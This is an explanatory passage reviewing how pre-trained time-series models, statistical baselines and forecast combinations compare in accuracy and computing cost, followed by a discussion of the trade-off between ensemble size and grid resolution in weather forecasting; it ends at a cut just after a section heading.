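*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (Neupane, 2026) compared 24 forecasting set-ups on ESHED-38, a set of daily meter readings from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. Each set-up predicted every home's demand for the next 30 days, once a week for 48 weeks. Neupane estimated the CRPS from nine quantiles and divided it by each home's typical change from one week to the next. The table shows the scores for the first seven days of each forecast and the total computing time for all 48 weeks.

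| Method | Scaled CRPS | Coverage of 80% intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.528 | 78% | 8.5 seconds |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.529 | 81% | 3.3 minutes |
| Combination of seven models | 0.531 | 81% | 21 minutes |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.533 | 80% | 11 seconds |
| AutoETS | 0.543 | 82% | 4.6 minutes |
| N-HiTS (neural network) | 0.545 | 82% | 1.3 minutes |
| AutoARIMA | 0.546 | 82% | 17 minutes |
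| XGBoost | 0.564 | 74% | Under 2 minutes |
| TFT (neural network), with weather data | 0.616 | 71% | 55 minutes |
| Seasonal naive | 0.696 | 86% | Not reported |

Chronos-2 had the lowest average score and the shortest reported time. For forecasts one day ahead, it was significantly better than all 23 alternatives. At one week, it was statistically tied with the next three methods in the table, and at 30 days, it was tied with TimesFM-2.5 and two combinations. The seven-model combination took almost 150 times as long as Chronos-2 and was about as accurate.

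The methods differ much less in accuracy than in computing time. AutoETS took 32 times as long as Chronos-2, and its CRPS was 2.8% higher. Neupane's analysis of a decision-tree model suggests why so many methods did well. Average use over the past seven days accounted for 75% of the improvement from the model's splits. If most of the predictable variation is a slowly changing level, exponential smoothing can capture it too.

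The results for TFT, the slowest network, are weaker evidence than they appear. Its 55 minutes cover three training runs from different random starting points, so one run took about 18 minutes. Its weather inputs were also probably wrong. On 68% of dates, at least one temperature value also appears on two or more other dates, even though some values are recorded to eight decimal places. Neupane concludes that someone had probably filled gaps in the record by reusing one year's weather. The suspect dates cover almost the whole test period. Without weather data, TFT scored 0.564, the same as XGBoost. N-HiTS, also without weather data, scored close to AutoETS in less than a third of the time.

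XGBoost's point forecasts were only about 2% less accurate than those of Chronos-2, but its CRPS was 7% higher, partly because its intervals were too narrow. Neupane built the intervals by conformal prediction from eight past errors for each home and day ahead. With so few errors, intervals set at the uncorrected 80% quantile should cover only about 73% of new outcomes if the software interpolates between errors in the usual way, and the observed coverage was 74%. Pooling errors across homes, as a retailer could across similar products, might have fixed much of this undercoverage.

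No method predicted the start of the heating season. In one week at the beginning of December 2024, the combination's point error more than doubled. A reliable weather forecast might have helped, but a larger model using only past consumption probably wouldn't have.

### How much of the time difference depends on hardware

Neupane ran the pre-trained models on a GPU. On eight CPU cores, Chronos-2 would take 51 to 77 seconds instead of 8.5 if it slowed by the same factor of 6 to 9 as in the FETS tests. That is still well below AutoETS's 276 seconds. But AutoETS fits each home separately, so its time could fall almost in proportion to the number of cores used.

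Running time also depends on software, model design and how often models are refitted. TimesFM-2.5 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Chronos-2 but took 24 times as long on the same GPU. Neupane refitted the statistical models every four weeks, and weekly refitting could have made them take up to four times as long.

The faster model can cost more to run once hardware prices are included. At the measured speeds, weekly forecasts for a million homes would take Chronos-2 about 1.3 hours and AutoETS 42 hours. At the retail studies' prices of $3.50 an hour for a machine with a GPU and $0.05 for a CPU core, Chronos-2 would cost about $4.50 a week. AutoETS would cost $2.10 if it had used one core in Neupane's test and $8.40 if it had used four, but the paper doesn't give the number of cores. These amounts are all tiny for a utility with a million customers, so accuracy and the staff time needed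 to maintain the system would matter more.

### Accuracy on 54 energy datasets

The FETS benchmark covers a much wider range of energy data, including electricity, heat and mobility. Obermeier and colleagues measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, rescaled to make datasets comparable. This measure scores only point forecasts, not the quality of the prediction intervals.

| Method | Median scaled error |
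|---|---|
| Chronos-2, with covariates | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2, with covariates | 0.474 |
| XGBoost | 0.611 |
| Random forest | 0.696 |

Chronos-2's median error was 23% lower than XGBoost's, although XGBoost had trained on the full history of each dataset. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the decision-tree methods were tuned extensively.

Adding more history stopped improving accuracy beyond a certain length, so users may be able to shorten the input and use less computing without making forecasts worse. Errors were strongly related to how irregular a series was, and they were lower for national totals than for small units. Random variation cancels out in totals, as it did for Walmart's sales.

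The advantage may not hold for every kind of energy data. Obermeier and colleagues cite Hornek and colleagues' study of electricity prices in five European markets, in which models trained for the task beat every pre-trained model. None of the pre-trained models in that study received covariates, which the best models in FETS used.

### Stock prices and other difficult series

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six pre-trained models on road traffic, Poland's electricity load and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. It also tested a random walk with drift on the fund, which forecasts the next price as today's price plus the average past change and takes almost no computing. For the price one trading day ahead, the random walk had an average error of 0.79%, compared with 0.80%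 for TiRex and 0.82% for Chronos-2. Daily price changes are very hard to predict, so a larger model can improve little on this forecast.

At 252 trading days, or about a year, TiRex's error was 8.34% and the random walk's was 9.74%. This difference is larger, but it comes from only about 31 test periods, all from a public price history that may be in the models' training data.

The pre-trained models beat the statistical baselines by far more on Poland's electricity load. Twelve hours ahead, the best model had an error of about 3.9%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. However, none of the three statistical baselines appears to use the daily cycle. A fairer baseline would have been to repeat the load from the same hour of the previous day.

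Models with accurate point forecasts didn't always produce reliable intervals. For traffic 30 minutes ahead, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only 7% of outcomes, while coverage for TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within 6 percentage points of 80% at every horizon. This version of TimesFM was much worse calibrated than TiRex, even though it has 200 million parameters and TiRex has 35 million. Users who need probabilities should check coverage at the horizon they need before comparing speed.

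### Contamination and simulated data

A benchmark is contaminated if its test data are also in a model's training data. The model may then partly reproduce outcomes from its training instead of forecasting them. This is a serious problem for pre-trained models because their developers collect so much public data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an analysis by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pre-trained models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change the measured percentage error by 8 to 29 points. A statistical model fitted only to the history of the series it forecasts can't benefit in this way, so contamination biases the comparison towards pre-trained models.

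Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on simulated data. They choose a formula for how a series behaves, add random shocks and generate new series, which can't be in any model's training data. They also know the true process, so they can check whether a statistical model had the right form. But TimesFM-3's training data included artificial series, some of which may have come from similar formulas.

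Ebrahim and colleagues generated 7,200 series from nine processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations each, and forecast 12 steps ahead. They fixed the methods and the main scores before making any forecasts. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average point error (MASE) in 16 of the 36 combinations of process and length, and AutoARIMA had the lowest in 10. The result depended strongly on the type of series:

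| Simulated series | Result |
|---|---|
| Monthly seasonality, two years of data | Repeating last year's values was best; TimesFM-3 was close to it on one process and about 30% worse on the other |
| Monthly seasonality, four or more years | AutoARIMA's error was 4% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's |
| A sudden jump in level | TimesFM-3 was slightly more accurate, with intervals about half as wide as those of the statistical methods |
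| Growth that has levelled off, 48 steps ahead | Repeating the last value was best (MASE of 1.11, compared with 8.37 for TimesFM-3) |
| Intermittent demand | Quantiles of past demand had a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3 |

With two years of data, AutoETS did badly even on series generated by an exponential smoothing process. Its MASE was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. AutoETS had the correct model among its candidates, but with only 24 observations it never selected a seasonal one. On these seasonal series, a forecaster could have matched or beaten TimesFM-3 at every length by repeating last year's values with two years of data and using AutoARIMA with four or more.

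On the intermittent series, which resemble slow-selling retail products, TimesFM-3 had about 15% lower pinball loss than the general statistical methods, whose normal distributions allow negative demand. The quantiles of each product's past demand, which a program can calculate by sorting the history, had slightly lower loss still. Demand in this simulation was independent from one period to the next, which favours such a simple method. Real demand with promotions or seasons may not favour it.

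Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 had the same long-horizon failure as TimesFM-3. On the series that had levelled off near 200, the average forecast fell to 128 by step 48 for TimesFM-3, 146 for Chronos-2 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. These models' long forecasts are worth checking against the series' recent level before use.

### Consistent accuracy and short histories

TimesFM-3's main strength in the simulation was avoiding very bad results. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and length, compared with maximums of 2.22 times for AutoARIMA and 3.50 times for AutoETS. This could justify the extra computing for a company with thousands of different series and nobody to check them.

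However, most of AutoARIMA's disadvantage came from comparing it with a seasonal naive method that was set up for monthly data. In a later test with more varied series, the statistical methods had to detect seasonality from the data. The worst ratios were then almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for AutoARIMA. Other pre-trained models were less consistent than TimesFM-3, with worst ratios from 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5 to 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt.

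Real data support the idea that pre-trained models help most when histories are short. Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and gave each method only the most recent part of each series. The table shows each method's MASE over the next 18 months.

| History available | TimesFM-3 | TiRex | AutoARIMA | Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
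| 24 months | 1.046 | 1.027 | 1.175 | 1.096 |
| 48 months | 0.961 | 0.956 | 1.019 | 0.955 |
| 96 months | 0.942 | 0.949 | 0.979 | 0.947 |
| All (median 281 months) | 0.929 | 0.916 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

With 24 months of history, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's. With the full history, it was only 1% lower than AutoARIMA's and the same as the combination's. These series have been public for years, so the pre-trained models may have been trained on them, which could have lowered their error.

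Ebrahim and colleagues therefore also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data end. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE (0.540), but its lead over TimesFM-3 (0.607) was not statistically significant. The Erbil readings are probably also free of contamination, since they became public only in May 2026, after the release of the models Neupane tested. So pre-trained models can do well on new data, but the size of their lead varies.

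The choice can also depend on the licence. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's released parameters, so a company would need a separate agreement. The licences for Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5 permit commercial use.

### Larger models or more runs

A user who wants more accuracy from a pre-trained model can choose a larger version or run the same one several times. One new family of recurrent models has five sizes, from 3.5 to 167 million parameters, and its developers timed them against other pre-trained models on the same GPU. On fev-bench, the five sizes made up the whole Pareto frontier of accuracy and running time, and each larger size was more accurate but slower. The smallest had a lower average quantile loss than TimesFM-3, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. Size is therefore a useful guide to running time and accuracy within this family,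 but not for comparing models from different families.

Running a model twice can also improve accuracy slightly. TimesFM-3's developers average its forecast for a series with its forecast for the same series turned upside down, and they set negative forecasts to zero where the history has no negative values. On the M4 series, these steps lowered the MASE from 0.929 to 0.923, or 0.6%, and about doubled the inference compute.

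Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Forecast*, went much further with a method called TTC4TS. It leaves the pre-trained model unchanged and produces 80 candidate forecasts for each series in three ways:

- It changes the history slightly, for example by smoothing it or adding a trend, and runs the model again.
- It uses small additional networks to adjust the history, the forecast or both by varying amounts.
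- It finds similar periods in older data and puts each one, with what followed, in front of the history as an example.

It then combines the candidates with fixed weights, which Liang and colleagues fitted on earlier data. They tested six models on six datasets with four horizons and three random seeds, for a total of 432 settings. The squared error fell by 6.4% on average and was lower in 420 settings. The average reduction for each model ranged from 3.1% for Timer to 13.2% for TimesFM. A 6.4% drop in squared error is equivalent to a drop of about 3.3% in its square root, which measures the typical error. The mean absolute error fell by only 1.2%, so the method probably helped most with large misses.

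The 80 candidates need fewer than 80 runs of the model because some of them only adjust an existing forecast. With 20 strengths of adjustment, for example, they would need 40 runs. The user also has to train the small networks and fit the weights for each dataset and horizon, so this is no longer zero-shot forecasting. A simple average of the candidates lowered the squared error by 3.5% without fitted weights, but it still needed the same model runs and small networks.

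The gain for probabilistic forecasts was smaller. Intervals taken directly from the spread of the candidates were far too narrow, with the 90% intervals containing only 31% of outcomes. The candidates are all variations on one model's forecast, so they can be close together and all be wrong. After conformal calibration, the best intervals had a 2.9% better interval score than calibrated intervals around the single forecast. A user who needs only intervals would get most of the benefit from calibrating the single forecast, which needs just one model run.

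### When extra candidates help

For squared error, Liang and colleagues give a formula that shows why combining forecasts can work. If candidate *k* has forecast *z*ₖ, weight *w*ₖ and expected squared error *R*ₖ, and the combined forecast is *z̄*, the expected squared error of the combination is

$$R = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k R_k}_{\text{average error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (z_k-\bar z)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

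The first part is the weighted average of the candidates' errors. The second is a reduction that grows as the candidates move further from their combined forecast. Suppose two forecasts are 90 and 106 and the outcome is 100. Their squared errors are 100 and 36, which average 68. Each forecast is 8 away from their average of 98, so the reduction is 64 and the average forecast has a squared error of 4. If the forecasts were 90 and 94, the average squared error would again be 68, but the reduction would be only 4. The average forecast would then have a squared error of 64, compared with 36 for using 94 alone.

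A new candidate forecast therefore helps only if combining the existing ones can't already produce it. If a pool contains forecasts of 100 and 110, adding 105 doesn't improve the best possible combination, because equal weights already give 105. Many of the adjusted forecasts in TTC4TS likewise lie on a line between other forecasts, so trying more adjustment strengths adds computation but little benefit.

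The forecaster also has to find good weights from limited past data. Let *R*\* be the error of the best possible fixed weights and *E* the extra error from using estimated ones. Enlarging the pool then lowers the error by

$$\underbrace{(R^*_{\text{old}} - R^*_{\text{new}})}_{\text{better options}} - \underbrace{(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})}_{\text{harder to choose well}}$$

Suppose the best combination of 10 candidates has a squared error of 50, and estimating the weights adds 4, for a total of 54. With 80 candidates, the best combination might have an error of 46, but if estimating the weights adds 9, the total is 55. The larger pool then takes more computing and gives a slightly worse forecast, as happened with the largest pools of ARIMA models.

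The combining method had a large effect on accuracy in the experiments. Choosing the best candidate for each forecast with hindsight would have lowered the squared error by 26%, so the pool contained many good forecasts. But when Liang and colleagues trained a classifier to pick one candidate for each forecast, the error rose by 23%. Before spending compute on more candidates, a user should therefore check on held-out data that the combining method produces more accurate forecasts as the pool grows.

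## Weather ensembles: more members or finer resolution

Running a model several times can also improve weather forecasts, but each run simulates the physics of the atmosphere and takes a lot of computing, so weather services have to choose between many coarse simulations and fewer detailed ones. They can calculate much of this trade-off, because a simple formula gives the benefit of each extra simulation.

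### Why weather services run many simulations

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how temperature, wind, pressure and humidity change in each cell over a few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. It starts from an estimate of the current weather, which always contains small errors. These errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, so two simulations with almost identical starting states can produce quite different weather a week or two later.

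One simulation gives no measure of this uncertainty, so forecasters run an ensemble of simulations, each with a slightly different starting state and often a slightly different version of the model. If 40 of 50 members show rain in Paris on Saturday, the forecast probability of rain is 80%.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs one of the leading global models, introduced ensembles into its regular forecasts in 1992 (*Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts*, 2022). Its main ensemble has had 50 members since December 1996 (Leutbecher, *Ensemble size*, 2017). In 2023 ECMWF reduced the ensemble's grid spacing from 18 to 9 kilometres.

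An ensemble's computing needs rise in proportion to the number of members, but much faster with resolution. Halving the grid spacing quadruples the number of grid columns and requires time steps about half as long, so computing rises roughly eightfold, or with the cube of the resolution. ECMWF's figures fit this rule well. One simulation at 18 km takes about as much computing as four at 29 km or 16 at 45 km, and cubing the ratios of the grid spacings gives 4.2 and 15.6.

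A finer grid improves every member because it represents mountains, coasts and storms in more detail. Extra members reduce only the sampling error that comes from estimating a distribution from a limited number of simulations.

### How the score depends on the number of members

For an ensemble with members *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and an outcome *y*, the CRPS is

$$\text{CRPS}_M = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

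The double sum has *M*² terms, but *M* of them compare a member with itself and are zero. The average of all the terms is therefore only (1 − 1/*M*) times the average distance between two different members, *X* and *X′*. This gives the expected score:

$$E[\text{CRPS}_M] = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\Big)E|X-X'| = \text{CRPS}_\infty + \frac{E|X-X'|}{2M}$$

CRPS∞ is the expected score of an infinitely large ensemble from the same model. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, derived this result for exchangeable members, meaning relabelling them makes no difference. The members don't have to be accurate or independent.

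If the ensemble is also reliable, the outcome behaves like one more member, so *E*|*X* − *y*| equals *E*|*X* − *X′*|. The infinite ensemble's score is then half of this distance, and

$$E[\text{CRPS}_M] = \Big(1+\frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\text{CRPS}_\infty$$

The table applies this to a reliable temperature forecast whose distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| Members | Excess over an infinite ensemble | Expected CRPS (°C) |
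|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.69 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.24 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.14 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.13 |

Going from 10 members to 50 lowers the score by about 7%, while going from 50 to 200 lowers it by only 1.5%. Leutbecher tested the formula behind these figures on a real 200-member ensemble, using wind, temperature and pressure patterns above the ground outside the tropics. The scores for 50 and 200 members were 2% and 0.5% worse than the estimate for an infinite ensemble, as the formula predicts.

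Extra members help less when an ensemble is overconfident, because its members are too similar. If the spread is half what it should be, having only 10 members raises the expected CRPS by 4.6% instead of 10%.

### The fair CRPS and when it misleads

Developers would like to test model changes with only a few members, but the ordinary CRPS can then give the worse version a better score. Suppose an ensemble's standard deviation is 1.5 °C when it should be 2 °C, and a developer corrects it. The expected CRPS improves by 1.2% with 50 members but gets 3.7% worse with four, because the sampling penalty *E*|*X* − *X′*|/(2*M*) rises with the spread.

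The "fair" CRPS removes this penalty by averaging only over pairs of different members:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{fair}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

A fair score has the same expected value for any number of members as it would for an infinite ensemble. Leutbecher concludes that two to four members may be enough for standard tests of a new model version.

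A related adjustment estimates the score for any chosen ensemble size. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (Ben Bouallégue, Ferro and colleagues, 2019) used it to compare mixtures of coarse and fine simulations. Running eight members at each resolution took about 10% of the computing of the full experiment, and the estimated score differences between mixtures had a correlation of 0.99 with the actual ones. For such tests, cutting members is better than cutting days, because running the full ensembles on only 10 of the 92 days took about as much computing but gave a correlation of 0.93.

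The fair CRPS can mislead in other uses because it measures the quality of the model, whereas users receive a forecast from a limited number of members. A 10-member and a 50-member ensemble from the same reliable model have the same expected fair CRPS, but the smaller ensemble's forecasts score about 8% worse on the ordinary CRPS. A weather service deciding how to spend its budget should score each option at the ensemble size it would run.

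The correction also assumes that members resemble random draws. The five sales scenarios in the shop example did not, because they were evenly spaced quantiles. Their ordinary CRPS of 20.1 was close to the exact value of 19.9, but their fair CRPS would be much too low, at 17.6.

Weather ensembles can also violate this assumption. ECMWF creates members in pairs, adding a disturbance to the starting state for one and subtracting it for the other, so the two tend to be further apart than random members. With only two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, so a pair that is too far apart would score too well. Ben Bouallégue and colleagues found a similar bias up to day 6 when coarse and fine members shared starting disturbances.

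### Fifty fine simulations or 200 coarse ones

In the summer of 2016, ECMWF ran its usual 50 members at 18 km and an experimental set of 200 members at 29 km, which cost about the same. If both ensembles were reliable, their sampling penalties would be 2% and 0.5%. The coarse ensemble would then have the better score only if the coarser grid worsened the infinite-ensemble score by less than

$$\frac{1.02}{1.005} - 1 \approx 1.5\%$$

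How much a coarser grid can worsen the underlying score before extra members no longer make up for it depends on the computing budget. With a sixth of the computing, the choice would be between eight fine members and 32 coarse ones, and the limit would be about 9%. Services with small computers therefore have more reason to choose a coarse grid.

Baran, Leutbecher and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts*, tested both ensembles and three mixtures of equal cost on temperatures two metres above the ground at about 4,500 weather stations. They scored the forecasts before and after a statistical correction, which replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

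$$N\big(a + b\,\bar{x},\; c + d\,s^2\big)$$

Here *x̄* is the ensemble mean and *s*² its variance. For example, if *a* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1.2, an ensemble with a mean of 15 °C and a variance of 1 becomes a normal distribution with a mean of 16 °C and a variance of 2.2. For mixtures, each grid has its own mean and *b*. Baran and colleagues fitted the coefficients by minimizing the CRPS over the previous 30 days, using groups of stations with similar climates and forecast errors.

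| Members at 29 km | Members at 18 km | Day 1, raw | Day 1, corrected | Day 5, raw | Day 5, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.258 | 0.869 | 1.391 | 1.102 |
| 40 | 40 | 1.226 | 0.864 | 1.377 | 1.100 |
| 120 | 20 | 1.270 | 0.869 | 1.403 | 1.103 |
| 160 | 10 | 1.289 | 0.871 | 1.412 | 1.106 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.304 | 0.888 | 1.422 | 1.112 |

All scores are CRPS in °C. On day 1, the raw coarse ensemble scored 3.7% worse than the fine one, so its extra members did not make up for its coarser grid. Correction reduced the gap from 3.7% to 2.2% on day 1 and from 2.2% to 0.9% on day 5.

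Correction mattered much more than the choice of ensemble. It lowered the CRPS by about 30% on day 1 and 21% on day 5, and fitting a few coefficients takes almost no computing compared with a simulation. Even the length of the training period mattered more than most of the mixtures did. For the 50 fine members, training on 10 days instead of 30 raised the corrected day-1 CRPS from 0.869 to 0.894.

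After day 8, the corrected coarse ensemble became slightly better than the corrected fine one, probably because small-scale detail is no longer predictable by then. With a sixth of the computing, 32 coarse members gave the best corrected forecasts after day 7.

### Why correction and mixing change the answer

Correction removes many of the errors that a coarse grid causes at particular stations, such as a valley that is always too warm in the model. It also reduces the sampling penalty, because a normal distribution needs only a mean and a variance. If the variance is known, the error in the mean of *M* members raises the forecast's total variance by a factor of 1 + 1/*M*. The CRPS of a calibrated normal forecast is proportional to its standard deviation, so it rises by

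$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{M}} \approx 1 + \frac{1}{2M}$$

The penalty for having 50 members is then about 1% instead of 2%. Extra members and finer grids both improve corrected forecasts less than uncorrected ones, so a service that corrects its forecasts loses less accuracy by choosing the option that needs less computing.

Mixing the grids also partly averages out their errors, as combining different models does. On day 5, average temperature forecasts from the coarse and fine grids differed by up to 2 °C at some European stations. Correction removes much of the same error, which probably explains why the 40-and-40 mixture's day 1 advantage over 50 fine members shrank from 2.5% before correction to 0.6% after it.

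More coarse members can even make a mixture worse. For temperature on day 5, Ben Bouallégue and colleagues estimated that 50 fine members did best with about 25 coarse ones, and adding more coarse members lowered accuracy. The best mixture for the original budget was about 45 fine members and 20 coarse ones. Pooling gives each member equal weight, so 200 coarse members and 50 fine ones would give the fine grid only 20% of the total weight. Minimizing the expected CRPS gives the best weight for the fine grid:

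$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{C_{\text{coarse}} - C_{\text{fine}}}{R}, \qquad R = 2D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{coarse}} - D_{\text{fine}}$$

*C* is each ensemble's CRPS, and *D* is the average distance between two members, from either the same grid or different grids. If the coarse ensemble scores 1.03, the fine one scores 1.00 and *R* is 0.1, the fine grid should get 80% of the weight. If *R* is 0.06 or less, the coarse members should get no weight because they add too little new information.

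This may explain a result in *On the probabilistic skill of dual‐resolution ensemble forecasts* (Leutbecher and Ben Bouallègue, 2020), which used the same simulations without correction. Mixtures with similar numbers of coarse and fine members were generally best for temperature near the ground, but using a single grid was best about 1.5 km up. Hills and coastlines matter less at that height, so the two grids probably have more similar errors.

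### Rain, wind and newer grids

Gascón, Lavers and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical postprocessing of dual-resolution ensemble precipitation forecasts across Europe*, compared the same five options on daily rainfall. The mixture of 40 and 40 was generally the best, with and without correction, and clearly the best for heavy rain at short horizons. At longer horizons, the 50 fine members alone had the worst scores before correction. Correction again reduced the differences between the options, but by day 10 it also made the forecasts less able to distinguish wet days from dry ones.

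ECMWF now runs 50 ensemble members at 9 km resolution and 100 at 36 km, the coarser set mainly for forecasts up to 46 days ahead. *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Lakatos, 2025) compared the two sets on wind speeds at 8,726 stations. The fine ensemble was clearly better before statistical correction, but after correction the differences in continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) were no longer significant at long horizons. Adding all 100 coarse members to the fine ones significantly improved the corrected CRPS only up to day 2.

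The options in this comparison use different amounts of computing, unlike those in the 2016 experiment. By the cube rule, one simulation at 9 km takes as much computing as 64 at 36 km, so all 100 coarse members take less than two fine ones. Baran and Lakatos also added fine members to a set of 50 coarse ones. Adding eight lowered the raw CRPS on day 1 by about 5%, and adding 32 lowered it by almost 10%. By the same rule, these additions increased the total computing roughly 11-fold and 42-fold, respectively.

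None of these additions significantly improved the corrected forecasts of the probability of wind above 10 or 15 metres per second. However, strong winds are rare, so the uncertainty was large, and the corrected distribution's tail may have been too thin to represent them well.

### Why rare events need more members

If an event has probability *p*, the number of members that show it varies around *Mp* with a variance of *Mp*(1 − *p*), assuming independent members. Dividing the standard deviation by *Mp* gives the typical relative error of the estimated probability:

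$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pM}}$$

| True probability | 50 members | 200 members | 7,424 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 141% | 70% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 447% | 223% | 37% |

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, it appears in no member of a 50-member ensemble about 61% of the time, so the raw forecast is 0%. The rest of the time, the raw forecast is at least 2%.

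Average scores barely reflect this problem. The expected Brier score of a reliable ensemble with *M* members is also 1 + 1/*M* times that of an infinitely large one, so with 50 members it is only 2% higher. If the event has a 1% chance every day, a forecaster who always says 0% would have an expected Brier score of 0.0100, slightly better than the raw ensemble's 0.0101. The same factor applies to a version of the CRPS that counts only values above a high threshold. Scores for extreme quantiles are more sensitive to ensemble size. In a simulation with a normal distribution, Leutbecher found that the pinball loss for the 98% quantile was 7% above its minimum with 50 members and 2% above it with 200.

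The effect on decisions can be much larger. Suppose it costs 1 to protect a site from flooding and 100 to repair it after an unprotected flood. Protection is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flood is above 1%. If the true probability is 2%, a 50-member ensemble will contain no flood 36% of the time, and the operator will wrongly do nothing. This raises the expected cost from 1 to 1.36. With 7,424 members, this mistake would almost never happen. Leutbecher also notes in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that ensemble size matters most to users whose protection is cheap relative to the possible loss.

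The case for using 200 coarse members instead of 50 fine ones is stronger for rare events, because the larger ensemble halves the sampling error. But a coarse grid may be unable to produce the most violent local gusts or downpours, however many members are added.

### What 7,424 members added

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, tested a much larger ensemble than is practical with physical models. They used learned weather models, neural networks trained on past weather that take far less computing. For every day of summer 2023, they ran each of 29 separately trained networks from 256 starting states. Each day's set of 15-day forecasts took 45 minutes on 256 GPUs and filled 21 terabytes. Storage became a serious constraint, so they saved only 12 variables and published the networks and code so that others could recreate individual members.

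The full ensemble improved both the CRPS and the CRPS above a high threshold by less than about 5% compared with 58 members from the same system. The formula predicts a gain of about 1.7% for a reliable ensemble. The 58 members were therefore enough for most purposes.

The extra members made probabilities for extreme heat much more precise. In a 10-day forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of the 58 members in the small ensemble (17%) exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, as did 1,340 of the 7,424 in the large one (18%). The 95% confidence interval for sampling error ran from 8.6% to 28% with the small ensemble, but only from 17.1% to 18.9% with the large one.

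Mahesh and colleagues also scored the forecasts only when extreme heat occurred, using only the members above the threshold. By this measure, the large ensemble was about 20% better. Much of the gain comes from having more usable members, since having only 10 would by itself worsen the score by about 10%. The score is improper because a forecaster could improve it by exaggerating the chance of extremes. The large ensemble probably didn't benefit in this way, since its calibration and ordinary CRPS were no worse than the small ensemble's.

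The large ensemble also missed fewer warm extremes. In 3.5% of warmer-than-average cases, the observed temperature was above every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble. In the vast majority of those cases, at least one member of the large ensemble was as warm as the observed temperature. Ensemble size alone could explain most of the physical ensemble's misses, because even a perfectly reliable 50-member ensemble would have every member too cool in about 2% of all cases, and in a larger share of warmer-than-average ones.

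The larger ensemble's most accurate member was also up to 50% closer to the observed weather than the best member of a small ensemble. Nobody can identify that member in advance, so it can't help with forecasting, but researchers can use it to study how a heatwave developed.

### Getting more from fewer members

Fitting a distribution to an ensemble can replace many extra members. If temperatures are normally distributed, a 1% probability estimated from the mean and standard deviation of 50 members has a relative error of about 73%, compared with 141% for counting the members in which the event occurs. Counting would need about 190 members to match the fit. Craig (2023) showed in a talk that a normal distribution fitted to 50 wind forecasts was comparable to one fitted to 100,000.

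The approach is less reliable when the shape of the distribution is unknown, as it often is for rain. LMU Munich's *How large does an ensemble need to be?* (2022) describes tests with 1,000 members. The error in the ensemble mean fell in proportion to 1/√*M* even with fewer than 10 members. The error in the standard deviation needed up to 100 members to follow this rule, and the error in the 95% quantile showed no clear sign of following it even with 1,000.

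For very rare events, forecasters can fit a distribution to the tail alone. Mahesh and colleagues did this for the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles of average land temperature. They needed about 3,000 members for unbiased estimates, compared with about 7,000 when they read the quantiles directly from the ensemble.

*The impact of horizontal resolution and ensemble size for convective-scale probabilistic forecasts* compared finer resolution with extra members in AROME, a detailed regional model. Finer resolution helped more at very short horizons, and extra members helped more later. Forecasters can also reuse simulations they already have. Adding forecasts from neighbouring grid points was a workable substitute for more members during the first 24 hours, and pooling the three most recent ensembles also improved short forecasts.

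*Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis, 2025) describes a neural network trained to generate any number of temperature and wind forecasts for 122 stations from a limited number of simulations. The network can produce more scenarios with little computing, but it receives only the mean and standard deviation of the simulations, so if they all miss a storm, the extra scenarios may miss it too.

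## Learned weather models compared with physics-based ensembles

A learned weather model replaces the simulation with a neural network trained on past weather, and can produce another ensemble member in minutes on a few chips. The leading models now score better than physics-based ensembles on most standard measures. However, most still depend on physical models for their training data and starting states, and the published efficiency ratios don't include the computing needed to produce these inputs.

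### How a network replaces the equations

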